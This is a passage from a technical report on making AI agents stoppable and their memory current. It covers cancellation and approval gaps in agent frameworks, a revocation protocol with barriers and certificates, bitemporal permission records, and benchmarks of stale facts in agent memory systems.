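| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes |
| CrewAI | Yes | Yes, and the caller heard of the timeout only afterwards | Has no approval step before actions |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the five Python frameworks, the cancellation failures involved tools running on a worker thread, a separate line of execution that kept going after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. In LangGraph and the Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks, Khan also tested a version of the tool that Python can interrupt while it waits, and it stopped cleanly in all three. Similar code in LangGraph.js, which runs on JavaScript, did not stop. So whether a cancel button works can depend on the tool's code, which the person pressing the button can't see. OpenAI's framework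 avoids part of the problem by refusing to set a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt.

The approval failures arise when an agent starts several actions in one step. The framework pauses the action that needs approval but lets the others run, so the operator may reject a plan that the agent has already partly carried out. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request took effect during the pause, while none of the 694 actions that came in a later step or depended on the approval did.

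How often this problem occurs depends on how often models issue actions together. Khan connected four models to LangGraph for 1,200 runs of three tasks chosen to provoke the problem, with the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another. The action took effect during the pause in all 215 runs where the model had issued the relevant calls together, and in no others. GPT-4o issued them together in 44% of its runs, and DeepSeek's model never did. On the customer-service tasks of *τ-bench*, models mostly made one change at a time. But when Khan gave GPT-4o jobs that needed two consequential actions, such as releasing software and announcing it, it issued both at once in all 500 runs. Today's models are well ahead of the four tested and may group actions differently, but the frameworks' behaviour doesn't depend on the model.

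Khan also found 13 public reports of such failures from users of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Two were about cancellation, and in one of these a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after its user had cancelled it. The reports confirm that the failures happen in ordinary use but can't show how often.

Moving to sturdier software helps only partly. Temporal records each step of a long job so that the job can survive crashes, and unlike LangGraph, it didn't repeat finished actions when a job resumed. But a tool on Temporal could still take effect after the caller had seen the cancellation. The same tool stopped in time when it sent regular "heartbeat" signals, because Temporal delivers cancellations only in reply to those signals.

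*Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing damage in groups of agents, lists similar gaps in more recent releases. Cancelling a LangGraph run stops the program that is working on it, but a tool call may already have started. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received their messages keep working. Several frameworks can restore an earlier saved state, but this resets only the framework's own records. In LangGraph and CrewAI, replaying from that point runs every later step again, so an agent that had ordered the lamps might order them again.

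An owner also cannot count on the model to adjust when she tells it to drop something. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew a request partway through. Even capable agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions.

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a program outside the framework that must allow every action before it takes effect. In the same 1,200 runs, it blocked every unapproved action and added about a millisecond to each change. Like CommitGate, it works only if no action can bypass it. A single gate can guard the actions of one agent's tools, but the lamp order passes through a queue, an ordering program and a supplier, which may all belong to different companies.

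### Closing every route

Zhu and Wang's protocol is meant to establish that one permission can no longer cause anything new at any of these services, a state they call *root-scoped quiescence*. The root is the original permission, here the owner's permission to restock lamps. Other work at the same services can continue.

Each root permission has a numbered version, called an *epoch*. Suppose the owner's permission is in epoch 1 when she cancels. The protocol then runs as follows:

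1. A central ledger retires epoch 1 and moves the count to 2. The same entry fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already sent under epoch 1.
2. The issuer stops granting, delegating or enlarging any permission under epoch 1. Work that already holds the old permission can still act.
3. Every service that could produce an effect confirms the ledger entry and puts up a barrier, after which it refuses anything that relies on epoch 1. The supplier's system would now refuse to turn the reservation into an order. If it accepted the order just before the barrier, the order stands and the supplier issues a signed receipt for it.
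4. The services account for every carrier and every message. A carrier must have ended, have receipts for everything it did before the barrier, or have moved to another valid permission. A message must have exactly one recorded fate: a named carrier accepted it, a barrier rejected it, or it expired under a deadline that the service enforces.
5. Each service signs a statement about its own part. A verifier checks that the statements cover the whole list and refer to the same cancellation, and then issues a certificate.

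The services don't need synchronised clocks, because each one checks only whether a request arrived before or after its own barrier. The exposure window therefore ends only when the last service has its barrier in place.

The protocol tracks messages individually because two accurate reports can together give the false impression that no work remains. The agent's system may report that it has nothing left to do just after sending a message, and the queue may report that it is empty just before that message arrives. Let *T* be the list of messages fixed in step 1, *S* the messages that the services report having sent, and *A* the messages with a recorded outcome. The verifier requires *S* = *T* = *A*, with each message appearing exactly once. Comparing only totals could miss a lost message if another message were duplicated.

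### Three possible outcomes

The verifier reports *quiescent* if all the evidence is present and consistent. It reports *not quiescent* if it finds something still live, such as an unread message. It reports *indeterminate* if evidence is missing or contradictory. If it finds a live message but another service hasn't replied, it still reports *not quiescent* so that the owner learns about the message.

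A timeout never counts as success. If the supplier's system has not responded for an hour, it may have dropped the reservation, or it may have lost its connection with the order still pending. Another hour without a response wouldn't show which had happened. But if the supplier's system enforces an expiry by refusing to convert any reservation older than 24 hours, the passing of that deadline is real evidence, provided the system's clock is reliable and the reservation led to nothing else.

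The drawback of this strictness is that the result stays indeterminate indefinitely if a service never reconnects. The company can isolate that service or escalate the problem, but Zhu and Wang don't allow it to relabel the result as quiescent.

A certificate doesn't undo what has already happened. If the supplier accepted the order a second before its barrier took effect, the shop has still bought the lamps, and returning them is a new action that needs its own permission.

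### Work that also rests on another permission

The ordering program may be able to continue with the lamp order on the warehouse manager's permission. To check this, the system records every minimal set of permissions that is enough for a piece of work, and which set the work currently relies on. If either the owner's or the manager's permission is enough for the lamp order, the sets are {owner} and {manager}. If the order needs both, the only set is {owner, manager}.

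In the either-or case, the manager's grant can allow the work to continue, much as the company's direct grant did for the agent in World B. But the system must first switch to that grant. In one atomic step, it has to check that the manager's permission is current and covers the order, record it as the new basis, and issue a single-use receipt. The remaining work must stay exactly the same, so an order for 500 lamps can't become one for 600. Without this step, the program would still be acting on the owner's revoked permission while appearing to act on the manager's. Each subtask needs its own receipt unless the same step covers it.

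If the order needs both permissions, the owner's withdrawal removes the only sufficient set, and the ordering program has to stop.

The check shows only that the manager's permission allows the order, and the manager may not want 500 lamps. For large purchases, a company would be wise to ask the manager before moving someone else's unfinished order onto that permission.

### What the tests covered

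Zhu and Wang ran a reference version of the protocol through 17 cases. The most informative compare ways of stopping the same late action. In these, a separate worker process scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation and then sent the action to a protected service anyway.

| What the controller did | What happened to the late action |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | Accepted in both cases |
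| Cancelled and retired the epoch, without a barrier | Accepted in the one case |
| Cancelled, retired the epoch and put up a barrier | Refused in both cases |
| The same, followed by a restart | Refused in the one case |
| The same, with a process that had opened the ledger before the cancellation | Refused in the one case |

Other cases left out a barrier, kept a message in transit or moved work to a second permission. All 17 cases ended as expected. A separately written checker gave the same results for all 17. It also rejected all 44 records that the researchers had falsified, for instance by changing the order of events so that a message was sent after the cancellation. The researchers had recalculated the records' digital fingerprints after each change, so the checker could detect the errors only from the contents.

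The tests used no real providers. Each action was a harmless entry in a local file, and names such as MCP and A2A only indicated the kind of service each case imitated. Zhu and Wang set the expected outcomes themselves, so the perfect scores show that the program follows its own rules. The comparison in the table still isolates the cause of the refusals, because only the barrier differed between the accepted and refused actions. The tests don't measure how hard it would be to add such barriers to existing services.

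### Services that can't be certified

Some services offer no way to query outstanding work, no barrier, no enforced expiry and no final receipt. Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can certify that such a service is quiescent. A service with nothing left to do looks identical from outside to one holding a delayed callback that will place the order tomorrow. A verifier that reports both as quiescent will be wrong about the second, and one that never reports quiescence will fail to recognise that the first has finished, so the only safe answer is "indeterminate".

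For a task delegated over A2A, Zhu and Wang require a record of any further tasks that the other agent passed on, as well as a barrier or final receipt. A2A's standard cancel command supplies neither, and MCP's acknowledgement gives even less information. A company that relied on these alone would get an indeterminate result for nearly every such task.

If a service can't confirm that its work has ended, the system running the agent could send all requests to that service through its own gateway and block new ones there when the task ends. The gateway couldn't recall work the service had already accepted. For expensive or irreversible actions, it is safer to limit the agent, before the task begins, to services that can later confirm the work has ended.

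A service missing from the list doesn't produce the warning that a listed opaque service would, and the verifier may then issue an incorrect certificate. The proof that certificates are reliable assumes that the list includes every route by which the old permission could take effect. Cloudflare had to make a similar list of exposed credentials in 2023 and missed four of them.

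## Storing when a fact was true: temporal databases and agent memory

A ledger can show whether work may continue only if it records the period when each permission was in force. One end date isn't enough for the refund of 12 April, because the owner's withdrawal took effect on 10 April but wasn't entered in the shop's records until 14 April. A *temporal database* stores such periods with the data. Some memory systems for agents now copy this design, but they have to infer from conversation the dates that a clerk would enter in a form.

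### Two periods in each row

*Managing Temporal Data* (Snodgrass, 1998) shows how to record the period during which each row of an ordinary table is true. One column holds the first day the row is true, and another holds the first day it no longer is. The next period can begin on that end day without a gap or overlap. In one example, a hospital lists a newborn as critical from 19 to 20 November 1997 and as serious from 20 to 26 November. A row with no known end gets the end date 31 December 9999, which stands for "forever".

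A *bitemporal* table has two such periods in every row, one for valid time and one for recorded time. Before the correction, the shop's table has a single row for the agent's permission to approve refunds:

| Row | Valid from | Valid to | Recorded from | Recorded to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 March | Forever | 1 March | Forever |

When the clerk enters the withdrawal on 14 April, the database leaves the valid period of row 1 alone. It closes the row's recorded period and adds a second row:

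| Row | Valid from | Valid to | Recorded from | Recorded to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 March | Forever | 1 March | 14 April |
| 2 | 1 March | 10 April | 14 April | Forever |

To ask about day *v* according to the records of day *r*, the database looks for a row where valid from ≤ *v* < valid to and recorded from ≤ *r* < recorded to. Someone reviewing the payment on 20 May can run two queries:

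- **Did the agent have permission on 12 April?** Here *v* is 12 April and *r* is 20 May. Row 1 fails because its recorded period ended on 14 April, and row 2 fails because its valid period ended on 10 April. No row matches, so the agent had no permission.
- **What did the records show on 12 April?** Now *v* and *r* are both 12 April. Row 1 matches, so the records showed a permission.

The same table shows that the only other refunds needing review are those the agent paid from 10 to 13 April. Without such records, a company may have to treat everything as suspect. Snodgrass gives the example of Hudson Foods, which recalled 25 million pounds of frozen hamburger in 1997. The contamination probably came from one slaughterhouse, but the company couldn't trace its patties back to their suppliers. He puts the cost of lacking an adequate temporal database at over $20 million.

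The extra columns make other rules harder to write. A ban on duplicate rows no longer prevents contradictions, because two rows can conflict for part of their periods without being identical. Snodgrass instead tests whether the periods overlap, meaning that each starts before the other ends. Rows 1 and 2 overlap in valid time but not in recorded time, so they are successive versions of one record and don't conflict.

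Snodgrass proposed adding support for time to SQL, the standard database language, in 1992. The standard added this support in SQL:2011, published in December 2011. According to the University of Arizona, the standard's "application-time period tables" are essentially valid-time tables, and its "system-versioned tables" essentially record transaction time. One table can be both. In a system-versioned table, the database sets the recorded dates, so the clerk can backdate the withdrawal but can't change when it was entered.

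### What overwriting loses

If the clerk had instead changed "forever" to "10 April" in the original row, the table would correctly show that the agent had no permission on 12 April. But it would not show that the table had still listed the permission as valid that day, so a reviewer would probably conclude that the agent had ignored a recorded withdrawal.

If the table kept only the recorded period, it would show a permission that existed from 1 March to 14 April, and the refund would wrongly look authorised.

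| What the shop keeps | Did the agent have permission? | Did the records show one that day? |
|---|---|---|
| Current permissions only | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| Valid time only | No | Can't tell |
| Recorded time only | Apparently yes, which is wrong | Yes |
| Both | No | Yes |

Snodgrass's *Developing Time-Oriented Database Applications in SQL* describes how the loss affects an office. Two copies of the same end-of-year summary contain different numbers because someone changed the data between print runs, and staff stop trusting the reports. An agent has the same problem when it has to explain an old action. If the owner asks in May why it paid the refund, it will look up its permission and find a record that forbids the payment.

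### How Zep and Graphiti keep both times

Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, apply the two periods to an agent's memory. Zep is a commercial memory service, and it runs on Graphiti, an open-source program that Zep also maintains. Graphiti stores people and things as points in a graph and the facts about them as links. If a customer writes to the shop on 20 April, "I moved to York two weeks ago", it proceeds roughly as follows:

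1. It stores the original message and the time the customer sent it.
2. A language model extracts the fact that the customer lives in York.
3. The software turns "two weeks ago" into a date, 6 April.
4. It finds related facts already in memory, and a language model judges whether any of them contradicts the new one over an overlapping period.
5. The old address, in Leeds, does. Graphiti sets its end date to the new fact's start date, notes when it made the change, and keeps the old fact.

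| Fact | Valid from | Valid to | Recorded | Marked invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer lives in Leeds | 1 March | 6 April | 1 March | 20 April |
| The customer lives in York | 6 April | – | 20 April | – |

If the agent sent a parcel to Leeds on 12 April, it used the wrong address, but its memory contained nothing about the move until 20 April. The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) credits this approach with keeping a faithful history of changes.

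Graphiti puts all four dates on one link, whereas the shop's table added a second row. Those dates are enough to reconstruct a single correction, because the last column shows that the end date was unknown before 20 April. But if the customer had said in March that the Leeds tenancy ran until 30 June, the earlier end date recorded on 20 April would apparently replace 30 June, which would then survive only in the stored message.

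A larger difference is that the shop's clerk knows which permission the owner has withdrawn, while Graphiti relies on a language model to detect that York contradicts Leeds. If the model misses the contradiction, both addresses stay recorded as valid.

The agent also has to receive the dates. According to Zep's *Key Concepts*, the text Zep prepares for an agent includes the dates when facts became valid and invalid. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) objects that Zep ignores time when it retrieves memories. Both can be true if the dates appear beside the facts a search returns but don't affect which facts it returns.

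### How often a search returns the old version

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measures what happens when a memory contains several versions of a fact. The benchmark uses 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as an athlete's team or a company's owner. The facts' dates come from Wikidata, a public database, so no system under test decides which version counts as current. Murshed tuned the methods on 424 facts and tested them on the other 468.

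The statements enter the memory in chronological order. One is that the cyclist Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe, and a later one is that he plays for TotalEnergies. The question is then which team Sagan currently plays for. Both statements match the question about equally well, because it includes his name but neither team's.

Most agent memories search using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and return the statements whose embeddings are closest to the question's. On the test facts, this method returned an outdated version first 53.0% of the time, slightly more often than the current one. The last column of the table shows how often the top five results included both a current and an outdated version.

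| Method | Current version first | Outdated version first | Both in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46.4% | 53.0% | 97.4% |
| The same, reordered by date | 92.5% | 4.9% | 97.4% |
| Overwriting, if the new statement resembles a stored one closely enough | 85.9% | 7.3% | 13.7% |
| Overwriting, if the new statement names the same person exactly | 97.2% | 0.4% | 0% |

Reordering by date is a simple repair, but it leaves the old versions in the results and works worst on the facts that change most. It succeeded on 96.7% of facts with two versions and on 53.3% of the 45 with three or more. The rate drops because the method compares the dates of only the two best matches, and the newest of three or more versions may not be among them.

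### The same first result, different answers

The agent's language model, which Murshed calls the reader, receives the top five results and answers from them. To measure the effect of old versions alone, Murshed built two memories that returned the same first statement for all 468 questions. Both identified the person each question was about and ranked that person's statements from newest to oldest. One kept every version, while the other replaced old versions as new ones arrived, so they differed only in results two to five.

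| Reader model and prompt | Memory that keeps every version | Memory that replaces old versions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, no dates | 32.7% | 98.3% | 65.6 |
| GLM-4.6, no dates | 68.4% | 97.9% | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, with dates | 98.3% | 98.3% | 0 |
| GLM-4.6, with dates | 95.7% | 97.2% | 1.5 |

The two memories would have scored the same on a test that counted only the first result. The memory that kept everything would have scored higher on a test that checked whether the current version appeared anywhere in the top five, because that memory always contains the current version.

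Qwen's errors came largely from the order of the statements. When Murshed gave it one current and one outdated statement, it answered correctly 85.0% of the time if the current statement came last and 31.4% if it came first. Reordering by date, the intended fix, puts the newest statement first and older ones closer to the question, so Qwen's accuracy fell from 55.8% with plain similarity search to 32.9%. Reversing the order of the same results raised it to 70.3%. GLM was much less sensitive to order but still did badly when both current and outdated statements were present.

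Showing the year beside each statement almost eliminated the problem for both models while adding only a few tokens. This fix depends on correct dates, which StaleBench supplies for every statement. A memory system that stores only the date it received a statement may give old news a recent date.

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in a different test. Each model received four numbered statements, which always included the newest version of a fact. When an obsolete version replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy on 74 questions fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 100% to 87.8% for Qwen3 14B. In every new error, the model answered with the obsolete value.

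Their prompt told the models that higher-numbered statements were newer and replaced lower ones, but the smaller model still failed here, probably because the "new" facts were false in the real world. For example, one new statement named Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the obsolete one named the true author, Beaumarchais. The models may have relied on what they had learned in training instead. The same problem can arise for an agent when a well-known fact changes after its model was trained. Both studies used only open models as readers, all well behind today's best models, which may resolve contradictions more reliably.

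### Recognising two versions of one fact

A memory system can retire an old version of a fact only if it can tell that a new statement is about the same fact. Similarity is an unreliable test for this. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, points out that "the timeout is 1800 seconds" and "the timeout is 3600 seconds" differ by one number, while a rephrasing that keeps the meaning may change most of the words. In a small set of labelled pairs, average similarity to the original statement was 0.81 for contradictions and 0.80 for restatements, so any threshold that catches the contradictions will also catch the restatements.

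Yadav, who sells a memory product called MemStrata, proposes a fixed rule in which a newer statement replaces an older one that has the same subject and relation but a different value. The hard part is then recognising that two statements have the same subject, because people seldom repeat a full name. Murshed tested this by shortening the names in every statement after the first wherever possible, so that the politician Marcelo Ebrard became "Ebrard" or "M. Ebrard", while keeping full names in the questions. The table shows how often the current version came first.

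| How the memory matches statements | Full names throughout | Short forms after the first mention |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Embedding similarity above a threshold | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Similar spelling to a name on a list | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| List of names with all their short forms | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| Similar spelling, applied to the question as well | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| Perfect matching of statements | 97.9% | 82.7% |

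Exact matching fails because it links only the introductory statement to the person. It stores the later statement about "Ebrard" as a separate fact, so the first statement is never replaced. The search then ranks the first statement highest because it contains the full name, as the question does.

Even perfect matching drops to 82.7%, because although the memory then keeps only the right statement, the search often fails to connect "Marcelo Ebrard" in the question with "Ebrard" in the memory. Identifying the person in the question before searching fixes much of this, and the memory already has the software to do it. Murshed knows of no memory system that does this.

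These scores are inflated for the methods that use a list of names, because the list contained exactly the people the questions asked about. With 2,995 names on the list, the spelling method fell 28.6 points short of perfect matching, up from 11.3. Spelling also cannot link "VR46" to the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi, because that requires a list of nicknames.

Using a language model to make the decision didn't solve the problem. Murshed gave GLM-4.6 each new statement with the four most similar stored ones and asked it to identify which, if any, concerned the same fact. The current version then ranked first 84.6% of the time with full names and 45.9% with short forms. The right candidate was nearly always among the four, but the model too often failed to merge it with the new statement. The model had no list of names to consult, and Murshed tried only one prompt, so a different set-up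 might work better.

Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, separate the two ways in which matching can fail. A missed merge leaves the old value active beside the new one. A false merge lets a new statement replace a fact it has nothing to do with, for example when a memory files someone's daily stand-up and weekly sync as one meeting. They introduced each error deliberately into a memory of personal facts:

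| Share of updates with the error | Missed merges: prompts that contain an old value | False merges: questions whose current value is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.0% | 6.1% |
| 20% | 37.0% | 22.5% |

When every update was matched correctly, none of the 1,200 prompts contained an old value, compared with 70.3% when no updates were matched. On LongMemEval, a set of long conversations without a list of possible facts, the models detected at most 6.2% of the updates they should have merged.

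Permissions can avoid this matching problem. The shop can number its grants, and the owner can withdraw a grant by citing its number. The software has to guess only when it must work out from prose which fact is meant, so an agent's right to pay refunds belongs in a table with identifiers, even if the agent also has a note about it in memory.

### Overwriting against invalidating

Once a memory system has matched two versions of a fact, it can overwrite the old one or keep it and mark it invalid. Murshed compared the two approaches using the same matching method. When matching was good, both put the current version first 97.2% of the time. Overwriting left 467 statements in the memory, and invalidating left 995. When matching relied on a similarity threshold, invalidating did slightly worse, putting the current version first 82.1% of the time, compared with 85.9% for overwriting.

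StaleBench tests only current values, so it doesn't penalize overwriting for destroying the history. Murshed acknowledges that overwriting is the wrong choice where the history must be kept as a record, as in an audit, and that nobody can undo a false merge once the memory has deleted the correct statement. For an agent that handles money or permissions, keeping the history seems worth twice the storage.

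Neither method is safe if updates arrive out of order. Murshed let the latest version of a quarter of the facts arrive before the version it should have replaced, as happens when someone forwards an old email. Overwriting by order of arrival fell from 97.2% to 72.9%, and the reader got no warning because the memory held only the wrong statement, with nothing to contradict it. Overwriting only when the incoming statement had a later date stayed at 97.2%, but fell to 48.8% when Murshed scrambled the dates instead of the arrival order. Invalidating by order of arrival is just as vulnerable, though it keeps the correct version so that someone can restore it. Rasmussen and colleagues write that Graphiti consistently gives priority to new information, so its users should test how it handles late messages.

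### What released memory systems did

Murshed also ran three released systems on 150 of the facts. The table's first column of figures shows how often the top memory included the current value and no old one. The second shows how often Qwen2.5 14B answered correctly from the system's top five memories. Qwen2.5 14B also ran the memory itself unless the table lists another model.

| System | Top memory names only the current value | Correct answers |
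|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity search | 46.0% | 57.3% |
| Mem0, release 0.1.118 | 57.3% | 72.0% |
| Mem0, release 2.0.11 | 48.0% | 62.7% |
| Graphiti, default search | 34.7% | 59.3% |
| Graphiti, valid facts first | 83.3% | 89.3% |
| LangMem | 77.3% | 83.3% |
| LangMem, run by GLM-4.6 | 14.7% | 61.3% |

Graphiti did the difficult part well, marking 157 facts invalid in data that contained 179 replacements. But its default search returned invalid facts alongside valid ones, and ranked an invalid fact above a valid one for 96 of the 150 questions. Developers have to switch on a filter to exclude invalid facts. When Murshed sorted the same results to put valid facts first, the share of correct answers rose from 59.3% to 89.3%. The test used the open-source program and didn't show the reader any dates. Zep's own service supplies dates, so its customers may see fewer errors than the test found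 with the default search.

In the older Mem0 release, a language model compared each new statement with similar memories and chose whether to add, update or delete a memory, or do nothing. When the newer release takes in new information, it only adds memories, although developers call the same command. It built 857 memories from 329 statements. Someone who installed the current version after reading about Mem0's update step would not get that step by default.

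Murshed's first scoring method exaggerated how much worse the newer release was. It identified each memory by the label of the statement that had last changed it, and the score fell from 91.3% in the older release to 18.0% in the newer one. Scoring the memories by their text gave the much smaller drop in the table. The older release had sometimes updated a memory's label without rewriting its text, so the first method counted old values as current. In the newer release, 62% of the returned memories had a label that belonged to a different person.

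LangMem, from the makers of LangChain, rewrites memories in place. This worked fairly well with Qwen. GLM-4.6, the larger model, turned the memories into career histories, such as a list of all Valentino Rossi's teams with years. In 72% of cases the top memory then named both the current value and an old one. About a quarter of these memories also mentioned years after 2020, which none of the statements covered, so the model had evidently added facts from its training. Some of these were true, but the agent's owner could no longer tell which facts came from the statements and which the model had added.

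Murshed rebuilt a fourth method, ERASE, from its published description. ERASE uses a model to keep, rewrite or delete the five stored facts nearest to each new one. The reader answered 98.0% of questions correctly when GLM-4.6 made these decisions, the best result of the four methods. When Qwen made them, ERASE also deleted facts about people the new statement didn't mention, and 13.3% of facts had no version left in the results. Marking those facts invalid instead of deleting them would have made the mistakes reversible.

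This is the narrowest part of the study, with 150 facts, one reader and one reconstruction. The percentages will change with the next release, as Mem0's did. The Graphiti result is more durable because it depends on how the search works and the cause is visible in the results.

### Labels that give the answer away

Yadav warned in June 2026 that a memory system can score well on some tests of outdated memory without tracking time. If the old statement carries a label such as "[OUTDATED]", "(legacy)" or "deprecated", a model can read the label and pick the other statement. When Yadav removed such a label from an earlier test, the accuracy of the comparison systems fell by up to 14 points.

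Such a label is useful in a real memory, and Graphiti's invalid dates are a version of it. But a test that supplies the label skips the step most likely to fail, which is noticing the change and matching the two versions. Yadav therefore recommends that a test's old and new statements be identical except for the changed value, so that only their order of arrival shows which is current.

The values themselves can also suggest which one is newer. In Yadav's tests with software versions, ordinary search with a forced answer gave the old value 15% of the time, compared with 35% to 40% in the other three tests. Yadav attributes this to the model being able to guess that the higher version number is newer. That guess would be wrong if a team had gone back to an earlier version because the new one was faulty.

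In Yadav's own tests, MemStrata answered 95% to 100% of questions about changed facts correctly, compared with 20% to 47% for ordinary search. But each test had only 20 to 30 scenarios, written as simple statements with one changing value, which is the form that MemStrata's rule handles best. Yadav says the limiting factor is extracting facts from messier language. That limit may be severe, given Deng and Sinchaisri's result of 6.2% on open conversation.

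## Noticing that a remembered fact no longer holds

New information can make a remembered fact false without anyone saying so. For example, a user tells an assistant that they enjoy cycling to work every day. Months later, the same user mentions having broken a leg and asks how to recover. The user doesn't mention cycling this time, but the assistant shouldn't plan a commute by bicycle until the leg heals. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this an *implicit conflict*.

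In a *co-referential* conflict, the old and new evidence concern the same attribute. For example, a user who said they lived in Seattle later talks about signing a lease and setting up utilities in Portland. In a *propagated* conflict, a change to one attribute affects another, as when the broken leg changes the user's commute. Some of these conflicts have to be inferred from indirect evidence. One invented user has got used to the pace of life in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. Bark scorpions live in deserts, so the assistant is supposed to infer that the user has moved.

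Replacing an old value with a new one works well when someone states the new value. On 300 questions about directly stated updates, *TEPA* (2026) found that keeping the latest value gave 89.0% correct answers, the same as its own more elaborate method. Murshed's StaleBench benchmark also states every change outright. The broken leg provides no new value for "commute", so a rule that only replaces old values with new ones would leave the memory of cycling to work in place.

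### Three questions about the same change

The STALE benchmark has 400 scenarios, half for each kind of conflict, covering 103 attributes of everyday life. One language model wrote each old statement, and another wrote a later statement that had to make the old one false without openly contradicting it. Researchers then reviewed every scenario and edited many. Each pair of statements appears in a history of 50 conversations, about 150,000 tokens long, in which nothing else is relevant to the changed fact.

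Each scenario has three separate questions. The table shows versions of them for the cycling example, with the scores of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the nine models that Chao and colleagues tested without a memory system.

| What the question does | Example | Same attribute | Spreading change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact holds | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
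| Assumes the old fact | Since the user loves cycling to work, which scenic route should they try tomorrow? | 30% | 14% |
| Silently depends on the new situation | I have to be at the office tomorrow morning. How should I get there? | 71% | 55% |

Gemini's average was 55.2%. The next best model, Qwen3.5-27B, reached 31.3%, and GPT-5.4 reached 15.7%.

Gemini had the same history for all three questions, so missing information can't explain the drop from 92% to 30%. A plausible but untested explanation is that a direct question makes the model work out whether the fact still holds, while a request for a scenic route takes the fact for granted, so the model can write a fluent, helpful answer without checking it. This resembles the agents that respected a withdrawn approval when they looked it up but often didn't look. Chao and colleagues examined the attention patterns of two Qwen models and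 found that correct answers went with relatively more attention to the newer conversation. However, they left out the questions that assume the old fact, because the models got too few of them right.

The benchmark dates each question to a time when the new situation should still apply, so a careful assistant would at least mention the leg injury when a question includes the phrase "since the user loves cycling to work". One could still defend models that don't mention it, because the question is the latest message and its writer may know that the leg has healed.

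### Retrieved but not used

Memory systems mostly didn't help. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, Zep scored 6.0% and Mem0 8.3%, while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 8.7% from a shortened history. Only LightMem did clearly better, at 17.8%. Chao and colleagues traced where its errors occurred.

When new evidence arrived, LightMem retrieved the three most similar entries from its memory. In 60.5% of cases, these included the entry that the new evidence had made outdated, but LightMem flagged only 3.3% of those outdated entries as needing an update. Nearly all of them therefore stayed in memory as if they were current, and they competed with the new evidence whenever a question came in.

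| What the question does | Search returned the new evidence | Old evidence ranked first | Wrong answer despite having the new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact holds | 77.5% | 88.2% | 56.1% |
| Assumes the old fact | 77.5% | 84.5% | 99.0% |
| Silently depends on the new situation | 67.8% | 25.5% | 78.6% |

Better search could fix only a minority of these failures. Ranking doesn't explain all of them either, because the old evidence seldom ranked first on the silent tasks, yet most answers were still wrong. In one case, a user had sealed their windows against coastal damp, and later described sweeping red grit off stucco and checking the drip watering for agave plants. When the user asked what to prioritise around the house in the current climate, LightMem retrieved both memories, but the assistant still recommended sealing the windows.

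### Deciding when the new information arrives

Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMEM, that settles such conflicts when it stores new information, before anyone asks a question. It works roughly as follows:

1. A language model extracts possible changes from the new conversation and files each under a heading in a fixed scheme, such as the user's health or current commute.
2. The system looks for older entries that the change might affect. It searches the same heading, then headings that common sense connects to it, and finally a limited selection of everything else. An injury thus leads it to check transport.
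3. For each older entry, a model chooses one of four decisions. *Keep* leaves it active, *stale* archives it, and *replace* puts a new value in its place. *Unknown* means that the old value is no longer safe to use but nothing has established a new one.
4. When a question arrives, the system treats only active entries as current. If the question assumes something that the system has archived, it blocks that assumption.

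With the same underlying model, this raised the average score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Each cell below gives the score for changes to the same attribute, followed by the score for spreading changes.

| System | Asks about the old fact | Assumes the old fact | Silent task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 30.0%, 9.5% | 0%, 0% | 11.0%, 1.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91.0%, 89.0% | 78.0%, 75.0% | 32.0%, 43.0% |

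The largest gains came on questions that assume the old fact, which the fourth step is designed to catch. CUPMEM fell well short of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 71% and 55% on silent tasks, where there is no false assumption to block and the model has to apply the new situation to its plan unprompted.

The fixed scheme also limits CUPMEM to the kinds of fact its designers included. They drew up the scheme separately from the benchmark's list of topics, but both describe a person's everyday life. A shop's agent would need a different scheme, with headings for suppliers, stock and permissions. CUPMEM also cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem.

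### Results from newer models

In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) ran all 400 scenarios with Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 39.5%. Sonnet saw only a short extract of each history, chosen by a search program, and the extracts contained both the old and the new evidence in only 58% of scenarios. Its score therefore can't be fairly compared with that of Gemini, which had the full history. The pattern was similar, though. For changes to the same attribute, Sonnet got 61.5% of the direct questions right but only 21.5% of those that assumed the old fact.

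Sun and He's system, StateAuditor, checks a draft answer before the user sees it. A GPT-5.5 checker used the obvious method of listing the claims in the draft and comparing each with memory. It found the outdated assumption in 88% of the direct questions it examined and in all of those that assumed the old fact, but in only 38% of the silent tasks. A draft of weekend ideas can list only places in Seattle without stating that the user lives there, so there is no claim to check.

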